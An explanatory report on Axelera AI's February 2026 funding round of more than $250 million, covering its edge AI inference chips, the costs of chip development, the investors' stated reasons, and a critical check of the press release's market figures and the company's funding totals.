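# Axelera AI's $250 million funding round of February 2026

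## What Axelera AI makes and how chip start-ups are financed

Axelera AI, based in Eindhoven in the Netherlands, designs processors that run artificial intelligence (AI) models at low power. On 24 February 2026 it announced a funding round of more than $250 million, led by the Dutch venture capital firm Innovation Industries. Axelera AI (2026) reported that it had attracted more than $450 million since July 2021. By November it was seeking about $400 million more, according to IO+'s *Axelera AI in talks to raise $400 million more* (2026). The company confirmed the talks but gave no amount.

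Axelera AI sells two chips and is developing a third. Metis, the first, goes into cameras, robots and factory machines. Europa, which began shipping in September 2026, works in servers. Titania, a data-centre chip for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), should follow in 2027.

### Running a model inside a camera

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights until the answers are right often enough. Inference is running the trained model on something new, such as a picture or question, to get an answer. Reuters described Axelera's chips as "for running, not training, AI models". A manufacturer may train a model once and then run it millions of times a day, so small savings per answer add up.

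Edge AI means running inference on or near the device that collects the data, rather than in a data centre, as chatbots do. A camera that checks parts on a factory conveyor for scratches, for example, could send its pictures to a data centre. But an uncompressed full-HD colour stream at 30 pictures a second comes to about 1.5 gigabits a second, more than an ordinary gigabit network cable carries, and the factory may have fifty cameras. Compression shrinks the stream but risks blurring away the scratches. The result also has to come back before the part has moved past the arm that removes rejects. Verve Ventures, an investor in Axelera, adds that sending data to a data centre and back uses energy and exposes the data to hackers.

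Processing data inside the camera avoids sending it elsewhere, but creates a power problem. Many industrial cameras draw their electricity through the network cable, and the basic standard for this supplies about 13 watts for the whole device. Nearly all the power a chip draws becomes heat, and a sealed housing with no fan can shed only a limited amount. As Axelera's chief executive, Fabrizio Del Maffeo, told Nenni (2025) in *CEO Interview*, power-hungry general-purpose chips work well enough in data centres, which have water cooling and large power supplies, but they are a poor fit at the edge. Metis usually draws about 10 watts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Edge AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250M+ funding round* (2026). That is low enough for a battery-powered warehouse robot, but it would use most of the 13 watts available to the camera.

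SiliconANGLE puts the speed of Metis at 214 trillion computations a second. Chip makers write this as 214 TOPS, for trillions of operations per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. If the scratch-finding model needs 10 billion operations per picture, a camera taking 30 pictures a second needs 0.3 TOPS, so one Metis could in theory serve about 700 cameras. The real number would be lower, because 214 TOPS is an advertised theoretical peak. A chip reaches it only if every arithmetic circuit has work at every tick of the clock, and real circuits spend much of their time waiting for data.

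A TOPS figure also depends on the kind of number the chip is multiplying. Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers that can hold fractions. INT8 is a format of 8-bit whole numbers, which can take 256 values; INT4 uses 4 bits and has 16. Quantization converts a model from a finer format to a coarser one. If one step stands for 0.01, a weight of 0.7431 becomes 74 steps, which the chip treats as 0.74. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and circuits for short whole numbers are smaller and use less energy. But quantization introduces a rounding error in every weight. These errors usually do little harm, though sometimes they make an inspection camera miss faint scratches it used to detect. Del Maffeo told Nenni that Metis preserves 99% of the original model's precision. That is a vendor's figure, and a manufacturer would still want to test the chip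 on its own products.

Axelera's design also reduces the movement of data within the chip, a much shorter distance than between device and cloud. Its arithmetic circuits sit inside or beside the memory that holds the weights, an arrangement called digital in-memory computing. Verve Ventures conflates the two savings and wrongly credits in-memory computing with ending the traffic between device and cloud. Any chip that is fast enough and cool enough to sit in the camera ends that traffic, and in-memory computing is Axelera's way of building one.

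### Bitfury, imec and the two founders

The company grew out of Bitfury, a group best known for Bitcoin hardware and blockchain software. Work began there in 2019 under the name Bitfury AI, according to Innovation Industries' *Dutch AI semiconductor startup Axelera AI launches with $12 million seed round*. Del Maffeo was Bitfury's head of AI and had earlier worked in industrial computer sales and management at Advantech and AAEON. In early 2020 the unit partnered with imec, a nanoelectronics research centre in Leuven, Belgium, to develop a new computing architecture.

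The other founder, Evangelos Eleftheriou, had spent 35 years at IBM Research in Zurich. TechInsights' *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge* describes one of his projects there, Hermes, a processor core that computed inside an experimental type of memory. He was already thinking of starting an in-memory computing company when Luca Benini, a professor at ETH Zurich, introduced him to Del Maffeo. Eleftheriou told Verve Ventures that he first planned to join Bitfury and lead the technical side of its AI unit, but this fell through when the pandemic disrupted Bitfury's AI plans. Del Maffeo then proposed that they found their own company, with Bitfury as one possible investor. They incorporated it in July 2021, with a core team from Bitfury AI, imec, IBM's Zurich laboratory, ETH Zurich, Google and Qualcomm.

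Sources differ on whether Axelera AI came out of Bitfury, imec, or both. Roos writes in *Ambitious Axelera aiming to bring edge AI to the masses* that the company was "spun out of" Bitfury, while others call it an imec spin-off. The first funding announcement exists in two versions. The subtitle of imec's version, *Dutch AI Semiconductor Startup Axelera AI Launches With $12 Million Seed Round*, names both Bitfury and imec as incubators, while the text on Innovation Industries' site names only Bitfury.

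Bitfury supplied the original unit and the man who ran it, led the $12 million seed round (a start-up's first substantial sale of shares) and took two seats on the board. Axelera received years of research on in-memory computing, algorithms and quantization from imec, which also invested, as did imec.xpand, a venture fund linked to it. Imec later became a supplier through its chip-development division, IC-Link, which provided design, packaging and testing services. Del Maffeo told imec in 2022 that imec's technical endorsement had also mattered a lot to other investors.

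"Bitfury incubation" is the better label because the unit existed before imec joined it. But the label could be read as meaning that Bitfury spun off a finished division, whereas Eleftheriou describes two people starting afresh after Bitfury's plans had stalled.

### What it costs to bring a chip to market

Axelera is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea to make them. It therefore doesn't need its own factory, which for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. But it still has to pay for all the work that comes before manufacturing, and it pays for most of that before it has anything to sell.

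The first expense is salaries. Axelera had more than 20 engineers and developers at its launch in 2021, more than 70 employees a year later and more than 190 by January 2025. Axelera AI (2026) reported more than 250 in slides for a European Space Agency event in May 2026. Assuming each employee costs the company $120,000 a year, which is probably not high for chip engineers, payroll alone comes to $30 million a year.

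*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the work of developing a chip. Engineers decide what the chip must do and how fast, lay out its main blocks, and write its behaviour in a hardware description language. They then try to show that the design behaves correctly before it is manufactured. This step, called verification, takes up to 70% of the total effort on some projects. Meanwhile, programmers write the software that customers need to use the chip. Other engineers turn the description into a physical layout of transistors and wires and send it to the manufacturer, a milestone called the tape-out.

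The manufacturer then needs a set of masks for each design, which are stencils that carry the pattern of each layer onto the silicon. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, a set costs more than $1 million at the 28-nanometre generation of manufacturing, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and around $40 million at 3. Smaller numbers refer to newer, denser processes. Fabrication takes three to four months. Wong and colleagues warn that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so the company fixes the faults, buys new masks and waits again. Start-ups often make a small test chip first to find out whether the central idea works. Axelera taped out a nine-square-millimetre test chip in December 2021, five months after incorporation. Del Maffeo used it to persuade investors that the team could deliver as well as invent.

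Published estimates of the cost of a complete chip design on an advanced process start at about $400 million. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designed a processor by itself, puts the usual cost of a leading-edge chip at "well over" that sum, with 18 to 36 months of work for a team of hundreds. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, notes that this estimate assumes a company that owns no earlier designs and develops everything from scratch. Start-ups mostly build smaller chips, license the standard parts and design only what sets them apart.

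Axelera's history supports Shilov's view. When samples of Metis were shipping, the company had raised $50 million in total, plus a $6.7 million loan from a Dutch agency, by TechInsights' count. Metis therefore reached working samples on about a seventh of the $400 million figure, and that money also covered offices, sales staff and all other expenses. The comparison slightly understates the cost of a chip, because Bitfury and imec had done research before Axelera existed, and samples are not yet a product. By January 2025, two months after the commercial launch of Metis, Axelera had raised $120 million. A realistic range for a start-up with one fairly specialised chip therefore seems to be $50 million to the low hundreds of millions. A company with three generations of chips, the last of them for data centres, needs more.

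These costs weigh most on companies that sell few chips. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on designing chips from reusable parts, sets out the arithmetic:

$$C_{\text{unit}} = C_{\text{RE}} + \frac{C_{\text{NRE}}}{V}$$

Here $C_{\text{RE}}$ is the recurring cost of making and packaging one more chip, $C_{\text{NRE}}$ is the one-time cost of design, masks, licences and software, and $V$ is the number of chips made. If the one-time cost is $50 million and each further chip costs $40, the full cost per chip is $5,040 when the company makes 10,000 chips and $90 when it makes a million. A start-up has to set a price that makes sense at the larger volume while it is still selling at the smaller one, and its investors cover the difference.

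Even after a successful launch, a fabless company with growing sales needs outside money, because it has to order chips months before delivery and pay for them before it earns revenue from them. Axelera also waited a long time for its first real sales. Metis launched in November 2024, more than three years after incorporation, and the full software followed in February 2025, Del Maffeo told Verve Ventures. Funding also has to come first, he told Vels (2026) in *‘We are here to stay’*, because large European companies hesitate to buy from a start-up that might disappear, and a big funding round reassures them. He has an obvious interest in that argument, but a manufacturer that builds a chip into a machine with a ten-year life does have to consider whether the supplier will last as long.

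### Equity, grants and venture debt

Axelera describes the $450 million as "equity, grants and venture debt". Equity is money that investors give in exchange for shares. The company never has to repay it, but the existing owners end up with a smaller share of the company. A grant is money for a stated purpose, usually from a public body, that the company receives without giving up shares or having to repay it. It tends to come with conditions and in instalments. The European Union's grant for Titania, for example, is for "up to" €61.6 million, so the final amount may be lower (Dina, 2026, *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*). Venture debt is a loan to a young company that an ordinary bank would probably turn away. The company must repay it with interest, and the lender often asks for a right to buy shares.

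Adding the three together gives a fair idea of how much backing a company has found, but not of its value, which comes from the price of a share. Investors who pay $250 million for a fifth of a company value it at $1.25 billion, but if the same money buys two fifths, they value it at $625 million. Tech Tour's *Fabrizio Del Maffeo* places Axelera in "unicorn territory" after the February round, which in venture capital means a value of at least $1 billion. That value would mean investors received at most a quarter of the company for $250 million of new equity.

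A company's funding total can also be much higher than the cash it holds. For example, a start-up that has sold $60 million in shares, won a grant of up to $25 million and borrowed $15 million can truthfully announce $100 million in funding. If half the grant has arrived, the company has received $87.5 million. After two years of spending $30 million a year, it has $27.5 million left and owes $15 million to the lender. Del Maffeo told Vels that Axelera had chosen to spend its capital quickly rather than make it last, so its cash balance is probably well below its total too. The February press release doesn't break down the $450 million into shares, grants and loans.

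## What the February 2026 announcement said and left out

Nearly all public knowledge of the February round comes from one press release, which Axelera published on 24 February 2026. Journalists, investors and a law firm published their own accounts within days, but they took most of their facts, and often their phrasing, from the company, so their repetition of the $250 million figure adds little independent confirmation. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised Bitfury on the deal, reprinted a whole sentence in which Axelera calls itself the global leader in power-efficient AI inference. The release gives the correct name of the European Innovation Council, an EU body that funds start-ups, but also calls it the "European Investment Council". The wrong name also appears in Osborne Clarke's account, in Sifted's *AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250m to take on Nvidia* (2026) and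 on the Council's own website.

Two of the accounts add some confirmation because they come from organisations involved in the deal. Osborne Clarke worked for one investor, and the European Innovation Council's fund was another investor. The Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026) gives the amount in euros, which is consistent with "more than $250 million" at any exchange rate below $1.25 to the euro.

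### Who invested

Innovation Industries led the round. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms with the company, and the others join on those terms. Axelera AI lists two new investors and seven returning ones.

| Investor | What it is | Part in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Industries | Dutch venture capital firm specialising in companies with new science or engineering | Lead |
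| BlackRock funds and accounts | Money that BlackRock, an American asset manager, invests for its clients | New |
| SiteGround Capital | Investment firm linked to SiteGround, a Bulgarian web-hosting company | New |
| Bitfury | The group in which Axelera began | Returning |
| CDP Venture Capital | Italian state-controlled venture fund manager | Returning |
| European Innovation Council Fund | EU fund that buys shares in young technology companies | Returning |
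| SFPIM | The Belgian federal government's investment company | Returning |
| Invest-NL | The Dutch state's investment company | Returning |
| Samsung Catalyst Fund | Venture arm of Samsung Electronics | Returning |
| Verve Investments | Swiss start-up investor | Returning |

Evertiq's *Axelera AI secures over $250 million to expand AI accelerator business* (2026) gives the last name as Verve Ventures, the brand the Swiss firm uses to publish its interviews with Axelera's founders.

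Axelera's announcement first refers to "prominent funds and accounts including BlackRock", and IO+ likewise writes of funds managed by BlackRock. This wording is careful, because BlackRock mostly invests other people's money through a very large number of separate funds, and its part in the round may reflect the judgement of a single team. Later in the announcement, Axelera treats BlackRock's participation as a sign that "the financial community" accepts its view of AI's energy problem, which one asset manager's investment of unknown size can't show.

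The release's subtitle credits "EU institutions" with backing the company, but only the European Innovation Council Fund fits that description. CDP Venture Capital, SFPIM and Invest-NL answer to the Italian, Belgian and Dutch states. These four make up more than half of the returning investors, and all have political as well as financial aims.

Samsung's venture fund owns shares in Axelera, and another part of the group manufactures chips for the company. Samsung therefore has an interest in Axelera's growth beyond the value of its shares, though nobody has published evidence that the manufacturing business influenced the fund.

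### What the money is for

Axelera said it would use the new capital to expand manufacturing, customer support and its partner network, and to develop its software tools further, but it gave no budget for any of these. The partner network dates from 2025 and includes software vendors, AI model makers and system integrators, which assemble cameras, computers and programs into a working installation. A factory that wants automatic inspection rarely buys a bare chip, so integrators often decide which chip to use.

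Sterling reported for Reuters in *European AI chip startup Axelera raises additional $250 million* that the manufacturing money was specifically for Europa. Del Maffeo said the company planned to launch the chip before June, but Axelera began shipping it in September. If the company had already expanded production for the earlier date, it had to wait longer for the first sales.

None of the four listed uses is designing a new chip. If Axelera kept to its list, the February money was mainly for making, selling and supporting the chips it already had, while the EU grant covered part of the work on Titania. Nine months later, according to Dina, the company wanted another $400 million to develop its chips further. But a list of uses in a press release is rarely binding. Unless the investment contract restricts spending, Axelera could use the February money for Titania engineers as well as Europa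 wafers.

The day after the announcement, Del Maffeo gave Vels a different kind of reason, saying that a large round reassures cautious European customers. He said large American corporations are more willing to bet on start-ups. The reassurance has some basis, because investors normally inspect a private supplier's accounts before they invest, which customers usually can't do.

It is unclear how long that reassurance should last. If someone bought Axelera and broke it up after four years, its venture investors could still do well, but a manufacturer with its chips in its machines could be left without spare parts. Del Maffeo also told Vels that this would not be the last round because "our ambitions are too big for that". Asked whether Axelera had "made it", he said it definitely hadn't yet. A company that plans to spend its capital quickly and then raise more depends on investors still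 being willing to fund it. The November talks fit what he said in February but had not yet produced a deal.

Axelera's announcement is mostly about the edge, and it describes data centres as running out of power and cooling. In the interview, Del Maffeo told Vels that Axelera was already expanding into "large-scale AI factories", meaning data centres built for AI, and that he wanted it to join NXP, STMicroelectronics and Infineon among Europe's established chip makers.

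### The reasons investors gave

The release includes statements from eight of the ten investors, all except BlackRock and Verve. The eight give broadly four reasons for investing: energy use, privacy, European supply and commercial growth.

Energy was the technical reason investors gave most often. Rogier Ketelaars of Innovation Industries described the cost and energy efficiency of inference as one of the main constraints on edge AI. Ivo Tzenov, SiteGround's founder, called the energy demands of central data centres unsustainable. Bitfury, the European Innovation Council Fund, Invest-NL and SFPIM also mentioned energy. Invest-NL linked it to the Dutch energy transition, and SFPIM linked it to rising costs.

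Tzenov, CDP Venture Capital and SFPIM mentioned privacy, since edge inference keeps data on site. The European Innovation Council Fund and Invest-NL instead mentioned data sovereignty, a related concern about which country's laws and companies control the data. A hospital that sends scans to a well-secured American cloud service may be satisfied with their privacy and still worry about sovereignty.

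All four public investors gave the third reason, European supply or competitiveness, while none of the four private investors mentioned Europe. CDP Venture Capital wants a European leader in inference hardware, and Invest-NL hopes for a "true European champion". Alan Vandenberghe of SFPIM was the most specific, saying the Belgian fund wants to strengthen Axelera's ties with Belgium, particularly its research and development in Leuven. These are legitimate aims for public money, but they make the investment weaker evidence of expected profit, because a state fund may accept a lower return in exchange for engineers in Leuven. The supply is also only partly European, since Axelera designs its chips in Europe but has them made in Taiwan and South Korea.

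The investors were enthusiastic but vague about commercial growth. Bitfury, Invest-NL and the European Innovation Council Fund all cited "traction", SFPIM pointed to customer adoption rates, and Ketelaars praised "real commercial execution". Samsung's fund spoke of a massive market opportunity, which describes the market more than Axelera. None of the eight gave a sales figure, a number of chips or a growth rate.

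All these people have an interest in Axelera looking good, because their funds own shares that gain value if customers and later investors think well of the company. Nobody expresses doubts in a press release, either. The statements are good evidence of who took part and of how each fund justifies the investment to its own backers or government, but judging whether the chips save energy or customers are buying many of them would require measurements and accounts.

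The investment is stronger evidence of confidence in Axelera than the quotations, because the investors put money at risk. How strong depends on who invested and how much. A returning investor has an earlier stake to protect and may put in a small sum just to keep its percentage of the company from shrinking. BlackRock and SiteGround Capital, as new investors, have no such motive, so their participation is more informative if they invested large sums. Jonathan Ballon, Axelera's chairman, said the $250 million reflects "growing market conviction" that the team has built the right architecture. That fairly describes what the investors believe, but the size of the round doesn't show whether they are right.

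### The market figures and their footnotes

Axelera supports its account of the market with three footnotes. The best of them accurately cites a 2025 press release from MarketsandMarkets for the forecast that inference will be a market of more than $250 billion by 2030. MarketsandMarkets, a market research firm, expects growth from $106.15 billion in 2025 to $254.98 billion in 2030, or 19.2% a year.

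The $255 billion forecast covers a much larger market than the one for Metis. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Inference Market* includes processors, memory and network equipment, in the cloud and on companies' own premises as well as at the edge, so much of that money will go to suppliers of products Axelera doesn't sell. An older forecast for edge AI chips alone, in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chips for Edge Applications 2024-2034*, puts revenue at just over $22 billion in 2034. That is less than a tenth of the $255 billion, even though it is for four years later. The two forecasts use different definitions, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is still too wide for the larger figure to be a useful guide to demand for chips in cameras.

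TechInsights' *When Will the Edge AI Chip Market Bloom?* puts sales of AI chips for data centres at $1.6 billion in 2018 and $138 billion in 2024, while the edge market, which was larger until 2022, has stagnated. For an investor, this is a stronger argument for Europa and Titania than for Metis. Axelera can reach most of the $250 billion only if it succeeds in servers, where it has much less experience and Nvidia is far stronger.

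Axelera's $60 billion claim is wrong as worded. The company writes that "the edge AI semiconductor market" attracted more than $60 billion of venture funding in the past three years, and concludes that the market is fragmented and confusing for customers. Its footnote cites the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chip Market to Grow 10x in the Next Ten Years*, an article republished from the investment data site AltIndex. The article's figures cover AI chip start-ups of every kind, including those that design for data centres. They are about $15 billion for 2022, just over $20 billion for 2023 and a forecast of more than $25 billion for 2024.

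The source covers the wrong market and the wrong years for a release of February 2026, and over two fifths of its total was a forecast. AltIndex published the original on 28 April 2024, only four months into the year. The word "edge" may have come from the name of the trade group that republished the text, though that is a guess. The source doesn't show how much money went into the edge market, though customers may well find that market fragmented.

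Axelera also cites two market forecasts, within a few lines of each other, that are hard to reconcile. One puts the entire AI chip market, for training and inference together, at $100 billion in 2029. At the growth rate in the other, from MarketsandMarkets, inference alone would be worth about $214 billion that year, more than twice as much. Memory and network equipment explain some of the difference.

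In the remaining footnote, Axelera cites an article called *Training vs. Inference: The $300B AI Shift Everyone is Missing* for its statement that inference costs 15 times as much as training over the life of a model and that use is growing 31-fold a year. The 15-fold figure also appears in an April article on the AI industry by SiliconANGLE (2026), where it comes from estimates for one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, of about $150 million for training and $2.3 billion for running it over the next two years.

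That estimate may be about right for GPT-4, but no fixed multiple can hold for models in general. The ratio depends on how much people use the model:

$$R = \frac{c \times N}{T}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one answer, $N$ is the number of answers over the model's life and $T$ is the cost of training. A model that costs $100,000 to train and a hundredth of a cent per answer reaches a ratio of 15 after 15 billion answers. At a million answers it stands at 0.001. GPT-4 was one of the most heavily used models in the world, which puts it near the top of the range.

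SiliconANGLE's article gives a lower general figure, putting inference at 80% to 90% of a model's lifetime costs, or four to nine times the cost of everything else. If inference cost 15 times as much as training, its share would be 94%. The ratio also depends heavily on what counts as training. The $150 million for GPT-4 is small beside what a laboratory spends on experiments, failed attempts and research for later models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 alone. That sum covers many projects, so it can't simply replace the $150 million in the ratio, but it shows how much a ratio based on one model's training bill leaves out.

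Industry-wide estimates are even more modest. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* forecasts that inference will overtake training by 2030 and make up more than half of all AI computing. If inference typically took 15 times the resources of training, it would have overtaken training long ago.

The 31-fold growth in use is harder to believe as a general rate, and Axelera doesn't specify whose use it means. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity is more than tripling each year through new equipment and more efficient chips. Over two years, 31-fold annual growth would multiply use by 961, while tripling each year would multiply capacity by roughly nine. Use can outgrow capacity for a while if machines have been idle, and a single new service can easily grow 31-fold from a small start.

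It is still true that companies are spending more and more on running models, and cheaper inference would be worth a lot to them. But the GPT-4 estimate is for a giant model in data centres. A factory that runs a small inspection model on a Metis card pays mostly for the card, the electricity and the engineer who installs it, and the release contains no figures for those costs.

### What Axelera did not disclose

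The largest omission is the valuation. Without a price per share, outsiders can't work out how much of the company the new investors bought, or whether investors thought Axelera was worth more than at its previous round. The company could have raised a record sum at a lower share price than before if it sold enough shares.

Axelera also did not publish how much each investor put in. From the list of names, readers can't tell whether Innovation Industries supplied most of the money or a fifth of it, or whether BlackRock's clients put in closer to $100 million or $5 million.

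The announcement also omits the split between equity and other funding. The company calls the $250 million "funding" and an "investment", and describes only its longer-term total of more than $450 million as equity, grants and venture debt. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, calls the deal a "$250 million Series C investment". Start-ups letter their main share sales in order, so the label suggests that most or all of the $250 million was for shares. Osborne Clarke also advised Bitfury on the previous round and is likely to have the label right. But Axelera didn't use it, and the law firm's publicity notice doesn't break down the money.

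Outsiders don't know the conditions of payment either. Investors sometimes transfer the full sum on signing and sometimes pay in instalments, with later ones tied to a milestone such as the first shipment of a new chip. A company paid in instalments can announce $250 million when it has received perhaps $100 million. The contract may also give the new investors priority if someone buys the company. Suppose they paid $250 million for a quarter of the shares, with the right to choose in a sale between getting that money back first and taking a quarter of the proceeds. If the company sold for $400 million, they would take $250 million instead of $100 million, leaving $150 million for the other owners. Such terms are common in venture capital and can make a high valuation less impressive than it sounds.

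Finally, the release has no figures for revenue, profit, spending or cash in hand. It gives a count of 500 customers, which could be factories that each order thousands of chips or laboratories that each bought one card to try.

Private companies commonly withhold all of this, so the omission is no sign of trouble. But outsiders can't judge from the announcement whether the investors paid a sensible price. They may learn more if the company goes public. Del Maffeo wants to list it in North America within three to five years, according to IO+, and companies that sell shares to the public there have to publish their accounts. He has suggested a market value of $100 billion to $200 billion within a decade but has not given one for February 2026.

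## Funding records from 2021 to 2026: private rounds, grants and loans

Axelera raised its $450 million through share sales, loans and grants over five years. The table lists those on public record, with the running total reported after each.

| Date | Funding | Amount | Kind of money | Total reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Seed round | $12 million | Shares | – |
| 2022 | Dutch innovation credit | About $6.7 million | Government loan | – |
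| October 2022 | Series A | $27 million | Shares | – |
| May 2023 | Series A, second stage | Not given separately | Shares | $50 million |
| June 2024 | Series B | $68 million | Shares | $120 million |
| March 2025 | EuroHPC grant | Up to €61.6 million (about $66 million) | Grant | More than $200 million |
| February 2026 | Series C | More than $250 million | Shares, plus loans and grants according to one investor | More than $450 million |

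Bitfury led the seed round. Innovation Industries replaced it as the largest investor by putting in more money during the second stage of the Series A, according to RISC-V International's *Axelera AI increases its Series A funding round to $50m*. CDP Venture Capital and Verve Ventures joined at the same stage. Invest-NL, the European Innovation Council Fund and Samsung's venture fund joined in the Series B. A second Innovation Industries fund, which invests for the Dutch pension funds PMT and PME, also joined, according to the University of Bristol's *Axelera AI raises $68 million Series B funding*. The university hosts an Axelera laboratory and republishes the company's announcements.

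The innovation credit came from RVO, the Dutch government's enterprise agency. RVO lends to companies for risky technical development and can write off the loan if the project fails. Axelera has mentioned the credit but not its size, so the $6.7 million figure relies on TechInsights.

### The missing $14 million

Axelera reported a total of $120 million after the Series B. Adding $66 million for the grant and $250 million for the 2026 round gives $436 million, at least $14 million less than the total the company announced in February.

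The gap predates the February round. In March 2025 the company said it had raised "more than $200 million", according to the University of Bristol's *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant*, but $120 million and the $66 million grant add up to only $186 million. Axelera either raised the other $14 million or more between June 2024 and March 2025 or had left it out of the $120 million.

Axelera may have changed what it counted in its funding totals. RISC-V International's headline gives $50 million as the size of the Series A alone, whereas TechInsights gives it as everything the company had raised by then apart from the Dutch loan. If the headline is right, the seed round, Series A, Series B, innovation credit and grant add up to $202.7 million by March 2025, and to $452.7 million with the February 2026 round. Both sums closely match the company's totals. The $120 million reported in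 June 2024 would then cover only the Series A and B, which add up to $118 million. However, Axelera called the $120 million "the total amount raised" and mentioned Bitfury's investment and the Dutch credit among its earlier funds, which weakens this explanation.

If TechInsights is right, Axelera must have obtained roughly $10 million to $15 million elsewhere. Part of it could be a grant from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, a programme for young technology companies. The council has supported Axelera since 2023, first through the Accelerator, but has not published an amount. The rest could be a loan.

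Axelera may have borrowed from Kreos Capital, a BlackRock-owned firm that lends to fast-growing companies. BlackRock's *Kreos Capital* lists Axelera among the companies financed, but gives neither a date nor an amount. Axelera presented BlackRock as a new investor in February 2026, which suggests that the loan was part of that round. If Kreos instead lent the money before March 2025, the loan could fill the gap.

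If BlackRock took part by lending through Kreos, its participation would be weaker evidence that it expects Axelera to challenge Nvidia, because a lender mainly needs the company to survive long enough to repay, while a shareholder profits if it becomes very valuable. BlackRock may also have bought shares through other funds, and nobody has published the split. Axelera AI describes its backers, including BlackRock, as providing "equity, grants and other non-dilutive funding instruments". Non-dilutive funding, such as an ordinary loan, leaves the existing owners' percentages unchanged.

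In *Large funding round for AI semiconductor company Axelera AI* (2026), Invest-NL puts the February round at €210 million and says it "consists of equity, debt, and grants". Osborne Clarke called it a Series C, which suggests mostly or only shares. Invest-NL took part in the round and should know how it was funded, but it may have confused the round with Axelera's lifetime total, which the company describes in almost the same words. Invest-NL also names a participant, Wealthberry, that is missing from Axelera's own list.

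The mix of shares, loans and grants affects any estimate of the company's value. The EIC Scaling Club, an EU-funded network of young technology companies, called the round a "near-unicorn" moment, which implies a value just under $1 billion. Tech Tour, which placed Axelera in "unicorn territory", helps run the club, so the two estimates are hardly independent. If $70 million of the $250 million was loans and grants, the new shares would make up 18% of a company worth $1 billion, rather than 25%.

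### How the EuroHPC grant works

The EU and European governments use the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking to buy supercomputers and pay for the technology to build them. Its grant to Axelera is part of DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe), a project meant to produce European processors for supercomputers so that European laboratories depend less on American and Asian suppliers.

The project has 38 partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and a first-phase budget of €240 million. According to heise online's *RISC-V chips for a digitally autonomous EU*, the partners plan three chiplets, small chips that are combined in one package. Openchip of Spain leads the work on a chiplet for calculations on long lists of numbers, and Codasip of the Czech Republic leads the work on a general-purpose processor. Axelera has to deliver the AI inference processor, called Titania, and can receive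 up to €61.6 million, just over a quarter of the budget. DARE (2025) also names Axelera as one of the project's technical leads.

EuroHPC JU (2025) puts the EU's contribution to the project at up to €120 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, with matching money from the participating states. The University of Bologna's *DARE SGA 1* lists the entire €240 million as an EU contribution, but EuroHPC handles the money, so its account is more reliable. If Axelera's grant follows the same split, about €31 million comes from the EU and about €31 million from national governments. Axelera said it would expand its research teams in the Netherlands, Italy and Belgium for the project. TUM's *Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe* lists all three among the participating countries, so they are the most likely to pay the national half of Axelera's grant.

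The €61.6 million is a maximum. Under the usual Horizon Europe rules, partners receive an advance, further payments as the funding body accepts their periodic reports on costs and results, and a final instalment after the project ends. A partner that spends less than planned, or claims costs the rules don't cover, receives less than the maximum. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives March to August 2025 as the first reporting period in its entry *Digital Autonomy for RISC-V in Europe (Specific Grant Agreement 1)*. No public record gives the amount Axelera has received.

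The University of Bologna dates the first phase from March 2025 to the end of February 2028. EuroHPC JU's project page gives an end date of February 2030, probably because the wider six-year agreement ends then. On the three-year schedule, Axelera was a third of the way through when it announced its $450 million total. If it earns the grant evenly, it had earned about €21 million by then, and more than $40 million of the announced total depended on work it had not yet done. Axelera may have received some of that money early through the advance.

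The grant committed Axelera to building a processor for supercomputers, a market it had never sold to, while it was still trying to establish Metis in cameras and factories. The company was already planning data-centre products in June 2024, so the grant probably sped up an existing plan.

### How much came from public bodies

Invest-NL has published more about its stake than any other investor has. It invested €15 million in the Series B (Invest-NL, 2024) and €20 million in the February 2026 round. Invest-NL's *Axelera AI* dates the second investment to December 2025, two months before the round was announced.

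Invest-NL's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, divides that €20 million into a €12.5 million loan and €7.5 million for shares. However, its year-end list records Invest-NL's entire commitment to Axelera, €38,250,965, as shares. The loan is most likely convertible, meaning that the lender exchanges it for shares when the company completes its next round. Existing shareholders often use such loans to fund a company while it negotiates with new investors. The total is €3.25 million more than the two announced investments combined. Invest-NL doesn't explain the difference, but it must date from before 2025, because that year's commitments to Axelera came to exactly €20 million.

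The money comes from Invest-NL's Deep Tech Fonds, which the Dutch economics ministry and Invest-NL finance equally. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in June that the fund had spent most of its original €250 million on 14 companies and would grow to €610 million. Axelera's €38 million is about 15% of the original fund, roughly twice an equal share among the 14 companies, which makes it a fairly concentrated investment. In the annual report, Invest-NL acknowledges a conflict between financial return and benefit to the Netherlands, and says it weighs the two for each investment.

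The European Innovation Council Fund took part in the February round but has not published how much it invested. Only a range is available, from the STEP Scale Up scheme, which invests between €10 million and €30 million in each company and aims to attract private investors into the same round. The European Innovation Council's *First companies put forward for major investments* (2025) lists Axelera as one of seven companies, out of 34 applicants, put forward under the scheme. At that stage, the fund still had to examine Axelera's business before deciding whether to invest. STEP's *Axelera-FAST* gives the purpose as mass production of Axelera's chips but does not include the amount.

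SFPIM, the Belgian state investor, and CDP Venture Capital, the Italian one, have not made their investments in Axelera public either.

| Public source | Amount on record |
|---|---|
| EuroHPC and member states | Up to €61.6 million in grants |
| Invest-NL | €38.25 million committed |
| RVO | Loan of about $6.7 million |
| European Innovation Council Fund | €10 million to €30 million if it followed the STEP scheme; its Series B investment is not public |
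| SFPIM | No public figure |
| CDP Venture Capital | No public figure |

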